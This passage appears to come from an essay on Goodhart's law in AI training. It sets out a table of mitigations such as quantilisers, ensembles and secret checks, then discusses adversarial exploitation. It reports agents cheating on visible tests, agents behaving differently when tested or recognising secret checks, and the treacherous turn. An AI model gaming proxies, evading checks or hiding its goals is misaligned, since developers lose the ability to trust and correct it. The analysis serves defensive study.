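| Quantiliser | Limits the expected overestimate | Limits the expected harm | Works only if the adversary can't influence the trusted distribution | A trusted distribution |
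| Early stopping | May give up real gains | Prevents a fall in V | No guarantee | A limit on the angle between U and V |
| Pessimism and ensembles | Favours reliable estimates | Helps unless the models share an error | An adversary can look for shared errors | A good measure of uncertainty |
| χ² penalty | Limits the use of rare, large errors | Can guarantee a gain in V | No guarantee if the adversary shaped the original behaviour | The correlation r and an accurate χ² |
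| Retraining | Little help | Corrects errors on new kinds of output | The adversary can look for new errors | New comparisons |
| Checking top ranks | Finds falls caused by heavy tails | Finds falls within the range tested | Fails if the agent behaves differently when tested | Measurements of V |
| Secrecy | No help | No help | Delays exploitation | An agent that can't work out the proxy |

### What remains for level three

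Most of these guarantees assume the errors are fixed, but an adversary can change them. Suppose the firm with 100 programmers gives its bonus to one of the ten with the highest line counts, picked at random. The programmer with the script then wins only 10% of the time, and the average winner does about 6.9 hours of useful work. But if nine others also write scripts, all ten candidates are idle. The quantiliser's bound still holds for the new mix of programmers, but the firm should no longer trust that mix and would need a record of behaviour from before it announced the reward.

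*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret. This addresses level three directly, because an agent can't aim at a measure it doesn't know. Vaid's experiments support this for agents that receive no further training. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, while few cheated without such a sentence.

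Secrecy doesn't last long, though, if the firm keeps acting on the proxy. Programmers can see who gets a bonus and work out why. Training a model on the proxy makes high-scoring behaviour more likely even if the model has never seen the formula. Secrecy also harms honest people, who can't tell what the firm expects or point out mistakes in the measure.

A firm that rewards line counts could occasionally read a few programmers' code without warning. A secret check like this is more useful if a model's developer keeps it out of training, because discarding or retraining models until they pass makes the check part of what the developer selects for. The check also fails if an agent can recognise it.

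The firm could also make exploitation less worthwhile. It could spread the score's weight over many inputs, which reduces manipulation in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. It could also reduce the conflict of interest, for example by paying programmers when the product works. These measures help with agents who respond to incentives, but they don't change what an agent wants.

The treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it has enough power, is the hardest case because developers can't detect a fall in V beforehand and there is no unusual behaviour for pessimism to penalise. Staying close to the original model doesn't help if that model already has the wrong goal, since a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could do 100 times as much harm as the original. Human behaviour would be a safer basis for the trusted distribution, but people can supply only a limited number of examples, and a system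 that generalises from them is another learned model that could also have the wrong goal.
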